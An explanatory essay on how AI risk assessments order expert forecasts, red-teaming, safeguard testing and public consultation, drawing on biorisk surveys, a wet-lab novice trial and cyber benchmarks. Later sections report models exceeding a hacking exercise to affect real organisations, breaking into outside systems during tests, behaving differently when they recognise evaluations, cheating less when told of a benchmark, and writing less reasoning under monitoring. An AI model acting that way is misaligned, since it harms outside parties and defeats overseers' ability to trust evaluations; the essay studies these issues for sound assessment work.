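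Even if a talk-first group's estimates did end up closer together, that might be because its members deferred to whoever spoke first. To find out whether talking first made them more accurate, researchers would need questions whose answers can be checked within months, like the ones about the reef.

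## Should experts be asked before or after they see test results?

Panels also differ in how much their members know when they first estimate a risk. The hospital panel could make its estimates before the red team starts work or after reading the red team's report. Experts who go first have to guess what the model can do. Waiting for the report avoids this, but the experts may then read too much into a single result, and nobody will know what they expected beforehand.

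### A forecast that a test overtook

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The experts then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI models turned out to have a particular capability. Forecasters call these conditional forecasts because each applies only if a stated result occurs.

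One scenario involved the Virology Capabilities Test, which AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, developed with 57 virologists. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on this test. Most participants didn't expect a model to do this until after 2030.

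Because the increase was so large, Williams and colleagues worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to check what models could already do. They found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best of five teams of virologists as of April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%. Models could probably also give strong long-form answers about biological threats, a second capability from the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

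The experts were wrong by five years or more about something that a test could settle, and this made their headline figure too low by their own reasoning. An overall estimate should equal the average of the estimates for each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. Suppose an expert sees a 5% chance that a model will match the virologists by early 2026, and puts the risk at 1.5% if one does and 0.24% if none does. Her overall estimate is 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24%, or about 0.3%. Once she learns that a model has already done it, only the first case is left and her estimate should be 1.5%. (The survey's medians needn't fit together this neatly, because different experts can be in the middle on different questions.)

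The conditional forecast was still usable after the test because it didn't depend on the date being right. Anyone who learned of o3's score could look up the experts' estimate for that case without reconvening them. However, the scenario assumed a test in early 2026, so a result as early as April 2025 might justify slightly more concern.

Experts in the survey also gave estimates for results that hadn't come in yet. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

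Asking the experts first also improved the testing. Williams and colleagues compared o3 with teams of virologists because the experts had said that matching a team's performance would matter. This path dependence was useful, because if they had run the test first, they might have compared o3 only with individuals.

### A survey on each side of a trial

The Forecasting Research Institute's next study of this kind had experts answer before and after a test. The study centred on the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble making a virus. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts who didn't yet know the results, asking what share of the novices in each group would complete all three core tasks.

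| Source of the figure | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Bad luck can't explain an error this large. If 27% of such novices could succeed with AI, the chance that four or fewer of the 77 who had AI would succeed is about one in a million. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, though the samples were small and the differences between these groups weren't statistically significant.

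Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the respondents the results and surveyed them again. Of the 65 who answered, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, but this drop is uncertain because a footnote gives the starting median for all 77 people as 0.2%, while the main text gives 0.3%. The individual changes are better evidence of a decline, because a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them.

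Such a surprising result had so little effect partly because the survey's definition of an outbreak included laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. Suppose a respondent puts the risk of an outbreak at 0.3%, with 0.2 percentage points coming from accidents and trained attackers and 0.1 from amateurs using AI. If the trial persuaded her that amateurs posed no risk, her estimate would fall only to 0.2%. Respondents did lower their forecasts of whether novices could produce a virus by much more than their forecasts of an outbreak.

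The trial also did not rule out a moderate benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial clearly refuted the forecasts of high success rates, but it provided much weaker evidence about whether AI helps at all.

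It's hard to say how much of the change in risk estimates came from the trial. Before the second survey, respondents saw each other's forecasts as well as the result, and their estimates of outbreak risk ended up much closer together. Some may have changed their estimates because of the result, and others because they noticed they were outliers. Three months of other news could also have contributed. To separate these causes, Parry and colleagues would have needed some respondents who saw only the result, some who saw only the forecasts, and some who answered twice without seeing either.

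No group gave its first estimate after the trial, so the study can't show an order effect. The 30 people who kept their estimates may have thought the trial had little to do with outbreaks. Or they may have been reluctant to change a number they had already given, in which case people giving their first estimate after the trial might have chosen a lower one.

### Did people update as they had said they would?

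The first survey also asked people how different results would change their view of the risk. Their later estimates could in principle be checked against these answers, but Parry and colleagues' post doesn't make that comparison person by person. It does give median estimates of outbreak risk for an imagined repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, which were 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did.

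The real success rate was 5.2%, and the median estimate after people learned it was 0.2%. That is close to the 0.3% for an imagined result of 5%, so people seem to have responded roughly as their conditional forecasts implied. This is weak support, partly because a result of 5% would mean something different for 2026 models than for mid-2025 ones. Parry and colleagues also asked about future trials in both surveys, and the text of the post doesn't make clear which survey the conditional forecasts come from. If they come from the second, people made them after they knew the real result.

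The starting estimate fits less well. The median respondent expected 27% of the novices with AI to succeed, which on this scale corresponds to a risk of a little over 0.7%, yet the median risk estimate at the time was 0.3%. Part of the gap may be due to the scenario, in which AI made success five times as likely, compared with a little more than twice as likely in the respondents' own forecasts. Respondents may also have given their overall estimate without working out what their forecast for the trial implied.

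The 2025 study also raises doubt about how well conditional forecasts predict people's later views. Its median expert had put the annual risk at 1.5% if a model matched top virologists. By the time of the Active Site survey, a model had done so, but the median respondent still put the risk at 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different mixes of people, which could explain the whole difference. Some respondents may not have known about o3's score, or may have stopped believing that the virology test mattered much. Asking about one capability may also make it seem more important than it does when people consider everything else that affects the risk. If so, conditional forecasts will tend to exaggerate how much a test result should change an estimate.

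Comparing each expert's advance estimates with their later one would help to tell learning from overreaction. Suppose a member of the hospital panel writes down three estimates in advance: 3% if the red team gets no working ransomware in 20 attempts, 6% if it gets between one and five, and 12% if it gets more. The red team succeeds three times, and she now says 10%. She may have learned something that the count leaves out, for example that each success took only ten minutes. If she can't point to anything like that, the vividness of the report has probably affected her more than it should. Without the advance estimates, neither she nor the committee would notice that her answer was higher than she had planned for that result.

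### Showing experts the test but not the score

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, took an approach between the two orders by asking cybersecurity experts about hypothetical test results. They showed the experts five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest task and 330 minutes for the hardest. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a model could solve and estimated the chance that a criminal group using that model would succeed in creating malware. They had seven and a half minutes to read about the task and write down an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise it.

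The experts started from professional forecasters' figure of 25% for a group without AI. They put the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve everything in the benchmark. Only seven experts answered every question, and Murray and colleagues left out the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

These forecasts are conditional on how a model performs on a concrete test. The experts don't have to imagine what "good at hacking" means, because they can read the task. They also can't be swayed by a particular model's score, because the estimates cover a range of possible scores. When a developer later tests a new model, it can look up the estimate for the hardest task that the model solves.

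The procedure could still have order effects of its own. Everyone saw the 25% figure first, which might have acted as an anchor, although people need some starting point to estimate an increase. Both groups of experts saw the same material and followed the same process, and the tasks became steadily harder. Someone who has said 30% for one task may feel that a harder one needs a higher number, whether or not it would help a criminal. The experts also held discussions between tasks, so only the first of the five private estimates was free of other experts' influence. Giving some groups the hardest task first would be an easy way to test for order effects.

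The later study with nine experts, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, also asked for estimates tied to benchmark tasks. The experts disagreed more about AI's effect as the tasks got harder. As models get better at these harder tasks, developers increasingly need the estimates that experts are least sure about. The study advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

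A benchmark can also narrow what experts think about. In their fuller description of the method, Murray and colleagues say experts must consider what broader capabilities they can infer from a model's success at a task. Someone who has just read about a Python exercise may picture better malware more easily than a flaw in an infusion pump. The pilot asked about only one of the six components of its attack scenario, so it didn't test how well experts make the wider inference.

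### Hindsight bias and anchoring on one result

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. In the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who learned how it ended judged that outcome to have been more likely than people who weren't told did.

Hindsight bias can cause experts to learn too little from a test. A virologist who hears that only 5% of novices succeeded might think they were obviously going to fail, and see no reason to change her estimate. If she predicted 40% three months earlier, she has to admit that she misjudged how hard the work is for novices. METR (2026) published lessons from one of the trial's researchers, who found the recorded predictions a very useful reference point. The trial surprised most of the experts and superforecasters,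 which is easier to establish from their forecasts than from their memories.

Experts who see the result first may also settle on an explanation too early. After the Active Site trial, some people argued that the novices had failed because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only through practice. Others argued that the models weren't good enough yet. Both explanations fit the headline result, but they have opposite implications for the next generation of models. Conditional forecasts don't remove this problem, although they could include a question about why a given result might occur.

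The second survey may show anchoring. After learning that 5.2% of the novices with AI (4 of 77) had succeeded, respondents gave a median forecast of 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026, and the middle half of their forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. But the original result is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 13%, even without allowing for better models. People can agree on a best guess while each remains unsure of it, but this is remarkably close agreement about models that most respondents couldn't yet have tried. Seeing each other's forecasts may have contributed to it.

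The choice of test matters as well. In *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions on a computer, and those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The novices with AI models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. A panel shown only this study would probably give higher risk estimates than one shown only the wet-lab trial.

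Even a single trial can leave different impressions, depending on which results the panel sees. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, about 5% of novices with AI completed all three core tasks, against 7% without it. But when Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the group with AI had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. Their best estimate was that AI multiplied the average novice's success by between 0.69 and 2.4. Experts who see the results before giving an estimate need at least all three of these findings, because the first alone sounds much more conclusive than it is.

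Estimates made without test results aren't neutral either. Hong and colleagues asked their volunteers during the trial how useful AI was. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those using it became less convinced that it did. Experts who haven't seen a model at work might similarly overestimate it, and the forecasts for the trial were too high. But the experts in the 2025 survey expected a model to take longer to match the virologists than it did. Asking experts first therefore doesn't produce a consistent bias that an assessor could correct for.

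### When the test result is out of date

A result can mislead experts who see it after the models have changed. The wet-lab volunteers mostly used models from the first half of 2025, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviews the volunteers' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with these models, and reports several serious mistakes in the models' advice that 2026 models no longer make.

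One of the tasks was to assemble two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. Volunteers first had to pick the right fragments from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 of them made the correct plasmids, a success rate of 21%, which suggested that poor laboratory technique was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted just 29 people who used both the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate at the laboratory stage was 12 out of 29, or 41%.

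This weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation for that task but doesn't rule it out, because those who chose the wrong fragments might have failed in the laboratory anyway. Anyone who lowered their risk estimate because the trial seemed to prove that amateurs can't do the practical work should probably raise it somewhat. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models handled badly written questions, which novices often ask, much worse than the 2026 models do.

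Models have also improved on the virology test. o3 beat 94% of the virologists it was compared with, and a later pre-release model that SecureBio evaluated beat all of them. Models' other laboratory skills lag behind. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. None of these studies repeated the wet-lab trial, so it is still uncertain how much current models help novices, and the 2025 figure of 5.2% is a poor guide.

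When results go out of date, assessors could ask for new estimates more often, and AI forecasters make this cheaper. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses several AI models to forecast catastrophic risks every week, including conditional forecasts for faster or slower AI progress. The specialists at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues also thought simulated experts could supplement human ones, if assessors use them in a structured process such as a Delphi survey. AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) explains that it is not yet known how well they handle conditional ones.

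For the slowest tests, developers may have no choice about the order. The Active Site trial ran for eight weeks, and a team of four needed more than a year to prepare and carry it out, while companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker benchmarks are still a good guide to the risk. Experts would then have to estimate the risk of most new models before seeing trial results for them. If they made conditional forecasts, a developer could act on a trial's result as soon as it arrived.

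That arrangement depends on being able to correct mistakes. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the protections if a later trial gives alarming results. It can't do that once people have downloaded the model's weights, so for an open-weight release, an estimate made before the trial has to be good enough on its own.

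## Should red-teaming come before or after experts describe the threats?

Williams and colleagues compared o3 with teams of virologists because experts had told them the result would matter. Experts can direct a red team in the same way, by writing a threat model before testing begins. Alternatively, the red team can test the AI model first, without a threat model, and look for anything that goes wrong. The experts can then write the threat model once they have the red team's report.

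Companies call both of these red-teaming. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry cases and research papers and found significant open questions about what the term means. They consider red-teaming valuable, but argue that presenting it as a solution to every risk comes close to "security theater".

### Starting with the threats

Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024, advises testers to start with the harm that could occur in the real world and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). In the team's experience, this produces more useful findings than starting with attack techniques. A failure would usually matter far more when a model summarises patient records than when the same model helps write stories.

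The experts still need to know something about the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that small models often lack the abilities that sophisticated attacks rely on, so testing for those attacks wastes time. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that OpenAI's threat modelling draws on early test results, past problems and likely uses of the system. Company staff usually choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early results, and outside experts then add detail or suggest other areas. In practice, this order starts with a quick look at the model, followed by a threat model and then the main red-teaming.

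Ideally, each area of testing comes with a hypothesis about what could go wrong, who would cause it and who would be harmed. This makes the results easier to interpret and use. If the hospital panel has already said that it would worry about working ransomware in more than 10% of attempts, 3 successes in 20 is enough to worry it. Ahmad and colleagues see it as an advantage that such hypotheses can "anchor" the findings. But testers who expect one kind of failure may stop looking for others.

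Tests that find no problems reveal little about dangers nobody tested for, so an assessment that starts by listing threats needs a separate argument that its list is complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes one. Its section on misalignment (AI models acting on goals their developers didn't intend) describes the threat model before the evidence, and one of the section's eight claims is that "threat modeling is sufficient".

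### Starting with the model

OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to discover new risks. Its clearest example of a risk uncovered by testing comes from GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations. Red-teamers found that the model sometimes replied in an unintended imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI then built protections and a test for departures from the approved voices. An expert panel would probably have thought of criminals cloning voices, but perhaps not of a model doing it by accident. Ahmad and colleagues don't specify how open-ended the instructions were in this case, so it shows that testing can add a risk to a list of threats, but not that testers have to work without a list.

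Open-ended testing can also find weak points in familiar areas. Testers of the image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps in how it handled misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, all of which a panel would have listed. OpenAI used some of their prompts to build automated tests that it could repeat easily. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that benchmarks measure only harms that are already defined. Red teams can also explore new ones. When models became more persuasive, Microsoft's red team explored how criminals might misuse this and showed that a model with weak protections could run a spoken scam.

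Narrow tests can also produce surprises. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to measure its cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. This showed the institute that the model might not stay within its task, which the exercise was not designed to test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

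Surprises like this are useful only if someone notices them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed a set of records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A developer can therefore partly repair an incomplete threat list if it keeps its old test records and rechecks them when a new risk appears.

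The main drawback of red-teaming first is that a striking failure can dominate the experts' list of threats. A panel that has just watched a model write ransomware may concentrate on ransomware and overlook less dramatic dangers, such as nurses relying on a wrong dose from the model. No experiment seems to have tested this with red-team reports, though it would fit the auditors' tendency to give too much weight to what they had just read.

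### How much the experts have missed

The better order depends largely on how complete the experts' list is. Suppose a model has ten serious failures, and the experts have thought of eight. A red team that works from their list has a 50% chance of finding each listed failure and a 5% chance of finding each unlisted one. A team with no list has a 30% chance of finding each failure. On average, the team with the list finds 4.1 failures and the other team finds 3. With these numbers, the list helps if the experts have thought of at least six failures.

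But the team with the list finds an average of only 0.1 of the two unlisted failures, compared with 0.6 for the team without a list. Those failures may be the most valuable to find, because nobody is planning to protect against them.

Assessors can roughly estimate how many threats are missing if the panel and the red team work separately and compare lists only at the end. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals in one catch and checking what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose the panel lists 12 threats and the red team finds 8, of which 6 are also on the panel's list. The panel has listed three quarters of what the red team found. If it has also listed three quarters of all threats, there are 16 in total. The two lists together contain 14, so about two are missing.

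The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to notice the obvious threats. If either group has seen the other's list before starting, the overlap no longer shows how much they have missed.

### Experiments on organised criticism

Red-teaming is one way to make sure somebody criticises a group's thinking. Management researchers have tested two others. In devil's advocacy, a person or subgroup attacks the group's plan. In dialectical inquiry, a subgroup draws up a rival plan from opposing assumptions, and the group debates both. A red team that looks for flaws in the panel's threat model resembles a devil's advocate, while one that draws up its own list of threats is closer to dialectical inquiry.

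Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with ordinary consensus in groups of middle managers working on strategic planning. Groups using either method made significantly better decisions, and their members reported rethinking their own assumptions more. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* reports that earlier research also found that both methods worked better than relying on experts without organised conflict.

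A red team often knows something that the rest of the committee doesn't, and groups tend to handle such information badly. *Information sampling and group decision making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006) explains that discussions usually focus on what everyone already knew, which leads to poor decisions when that shared information favours the wrong option. In an experiment on this problem, reported in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the shared information is more misleading.

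An appointed critic may also be less effective than a sincere one. Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* argues that real disagreement makes people think harder, and that it is hard to have a proper argument with someone who is pretending. Red-teamers are also assigned their role, but they can show the committee a failure instead of just arguing that one is possible.

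In a premortem, the leader announces that the project has failed, and each member privately writes down every possible reason before the group shares them. Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature on the method thin and corrects a popular statistic about it. Klein wrote in a 2007 article describing the method that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. The 1989 experiment he cited found only that people gave about 30% more reasons, and it didn't test whether those reasons were good.

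Collins also describes two direct tests. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu under five conditions. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its drawbacks alone or listing both its advantages and drawbacks. In 2016, Gallop and Bischoff divided 101 experienced managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Judges who didn't know which method each team used found significantly more creative and plausible risks in the premortem teams' lists than in the brainstorming teams' lists. The plan came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at spotting serious problems that the original planners had missed.

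The torpedo study is the closest match to drawing up a threat list, but related findings are less encouraging. *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) failed to replicate a 2004 finding that students became less overconfident after listing reasons why they might do badly in an exam, though this exercise was simpler than a full premortem. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) found that premortems did reduce overconfidence but made people more likely to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck. A developer's staff might similarly blame an imagined hospital attack on brilliant criminals and overlook their own weak filter.

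These experiments tested whether criticism helps, not when it should come. The premortem might still broaden an assessment in which experts describe the threats first. Before any red-teaming, the hospital panel could imagine that an attack has already succeeded and write down how it happened.

### Testing before and after safeguards

The order of some tests is less open to debate because they measure different things. Testing a model without its safeguards shows what it could do if someone removed or evaded them, while testing it with the safeguards on shows how difficult that is. A difference between the two results isn't an order effect, just as it wasn't in the earlier example where the developer added a filter between stages.

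If a red team produces working ransomware in 3 of 20 attempts without the filter and in none with it, a committee that sees only the second result can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or the filter is blocking it. If attackers get past the filter 10% of the time and then succeed at the unfiltered rate of 15%, they succeed in 1.5% of attempts overall. That rises to 15% if a reliable way past the filter becomes public.

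The test without safeguards usually has to come first because the developer needs to know what to protect against. Ahmad and colleagues recommend early access without safeguards for measuring baseline risk and for open-ended discovery. However, early versions can be harder to use and may not show everything the finished model can do, and some findings will be obsolete by release.

Testing several versions of a model is one answer to this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model in 2026, combines a broad study of its behaviour with separate tests for dangerous capabilities. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the card's description of the capability tests, which Anthropic ran on partly trained versions, the final version and a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. A low score could still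 mean that a model had refused or underperformed on purpose, so Anthropic had another model check 1,000 test transcripts for signs of this. Researchers read the ones it flagged and found no explicit cases.

Testers can try to defeat safeguards once they are in place, and need to try again whenever the safeguards change. Red-teamers working on DALL-E 2 found requests that got past its protections against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those protections before release. Safeguards have since improved. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. These results concern only the safeguards,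 so a committee can't use them to judge whether the underlying models have become less dangerous.

### Checking whether the model recognises the test

Some tests look at what a model chooses to do, such as whether it would sabotage its developer's research. A clean result is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. In the tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't mean the model believed it was being evaluated or acted on that possibility, but the figure is high enough that a committee must take it into account.

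Suppose the committee initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would sabotage research if it had the opportunity. A trustworthy model always passes the test. An untrustworthy one passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test and 90% of the time if it does. If the model didn't recognise the test, a pass should lower the committee's estimate to about 5%. If it did, the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

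The check on test recognition should come before the experts see the clean result, or at least alongside it. A perfect reasoner could read the result first and correct the estimate later, but a committee that drops any risk below 15%, like the one in the earlier example, would stop work on a risk estimated at 5% and might never make the correction. People also find it hard to disregard what they have already heard, as the mock jurors did with inadmissible evidence.

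The check doesn't show how large the correction should be, or even in which direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in safety tests than in similar real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A correct description of the purpose shifted the model's success rate in the opposite direction from an incorrect one, so an alarming result might come from a model that misunderstood the test.

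A newer model may react differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that it calls very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in its instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, chosen because the model was known to cheat on it.

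Developers don't always publish enough for a committee to make the correction. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs that test awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

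Making tests more realistic helps up to a point. Models can often tell tests from real use. Given one transcript of each, the four open-source models in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) would rate the test as more test-like about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a more convincing imitation of a real coding tool, and on ordinary tasks models did little better than chance at telling it from real use. They could still pick out the sabotage tests, perhaps because those tasks are unusual. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of four models, but they published the rates of test awareness alongside that result and called the result only initial evidence.

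An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often said it was being tested. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and criticises Anthropic for treating the refusal as a footnote. A committee should not count a missing Apollo report as a pass.

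The check is becoming less reliable because it depends partly on what models write down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI findings, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. According to the same article, OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. So a model that rarely mentions being tested may not have noticed the test, or may have noticed and not written it down.

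## Should the public be consulted before or after the experts?

Even a committee that interprets every test correctly has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the people who would bear that risk may disagree with its decision. In the hospital example, the developer could ask patients and nurses which harms worry them most before the experts start work. Or it could wait until the experts have settled on an estimate, such as a 3% chance of an attack, and ask patients and nurses whether that is acceptable.

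### How a deliberative poll works

Much of the evidence comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin first proposed in 1988. A random sample of the public answers the same survey twice. In between, participants read a briefing with each side's main arguments, then spend a weekend discussing the subject in small groups with trained moderators and putting questions to panels of experts who disagree with one another. Bradburn (1998) notes that participants complete the final survey without discussing their answers, at least publicly. A deliberative poll therefore records the public's view both before and after it hears from experts.

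Support can change between the two surveys for reasons other than the discussion. Suppose support for releasing the hospital developer's model falls from 50% to 40%. If criminals shut down a real hospital that month, support might have fallen anyway. A control group who answer both surveys but don't attend the deliberation event can show how much of the fall would have happened without it. If their support falls from 50% to 46%, the other 6 points are due to the deliberation event and participants' preparation for it. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the formal discussion, because participants also read the briefing and talk to family about it beforehand.

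The opening survey might also change people's later answers, by making them pay more attention to the subject or making them reluctant to abandon a view they have already given. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), the published version of a 2002 experiment, calls it conceivable but implausible that the opening survey alone explains the changes in deliberative polls, and points to earlier polls whose comparison groups also answered both surveys. Those comparisons rule out the survey as the whole explanation, but it might still make people respond differently to the discussion.

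To test that, researchers would need four randomly chosen groups, a design known as a Solomon four-group experiment. With invented figures for the share who would accept the model's release, the results might look like this:

| | No discussion | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| No opening survey | 40% | 60% |
| Opening survey | 42% | 54% |

The survey alone makes little difference, but it reduces the effect of discussion from 20 points to 12. If researchers surveyed everyone at the start, they would find the 12-point effect and could not detect the larger one.

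### An experiment that swapped two topics

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues randomised the order of topics in a deliberative poll (*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*). In March 2002, 132 residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut spent a weekend discussing two local issues. One was whether to expand, maintain or end passenger flights at the airport. The other was whether towns should share the property tax from new businesses, and whether the state should encourage or require this.

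The organisers put participants into 16 small groups. Eight discussed the airport on Saturday morning and revenue sharing in the afternoon, and the other eight did the reverse. On Sunday morning, everyone discussed both. Participants answered the same questions in an initial telephone interview, after the first session, and at the end. Because the groups differed only in what they had just discussed, the middle survey isolates the effect of the discussion.

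The table gives average attitudes on scales from −1 to 1, where a positive number means people preferred the first option to the second. "Optional sharing" combines voluntary agreements and state incentives.

| Preference | Discussed first | Initial interview | After first session | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding flights over ending them | Airport | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| | Revenue | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
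| Optional sharing over local control | Airport | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| | Revenue | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Optional sharing over compulsory sharing | Airport | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| | Revenue | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

Discussion had a large effect on one question, revenue sharing. People who had discussed it moved 0.31 points towards optional sharing and away from local control, while those who had discussed the airport barely moved. On the airport question, both groups became less keen on expansion, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Farrar and colleagues think discussion had less effect on views about the airport because it was already a familiar controversy. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles about it in the previous year, but had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

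The order made little difference to people's final positions. By the end, the two groups were almost level on optional sharing versus local control (0.23 and 0.25). Across the three scales, the change from the first interview to the last differed between the two orders by 0.08 to 0.11. A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that chance could explain all of these differences. But with only about 65 people in each order, the experiment could have missed a real effect of that size.

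Order may have affected what people learned. By the end, those who had discussed revenue sharing first answered 67% of the factual questions about it correctly, while those who had discussed it second answered 52% correctly. The two groups had started within 4 points of each other. People may have been more tired by Saturday afternoon. The result is only suggestive because it rests on very few questions.

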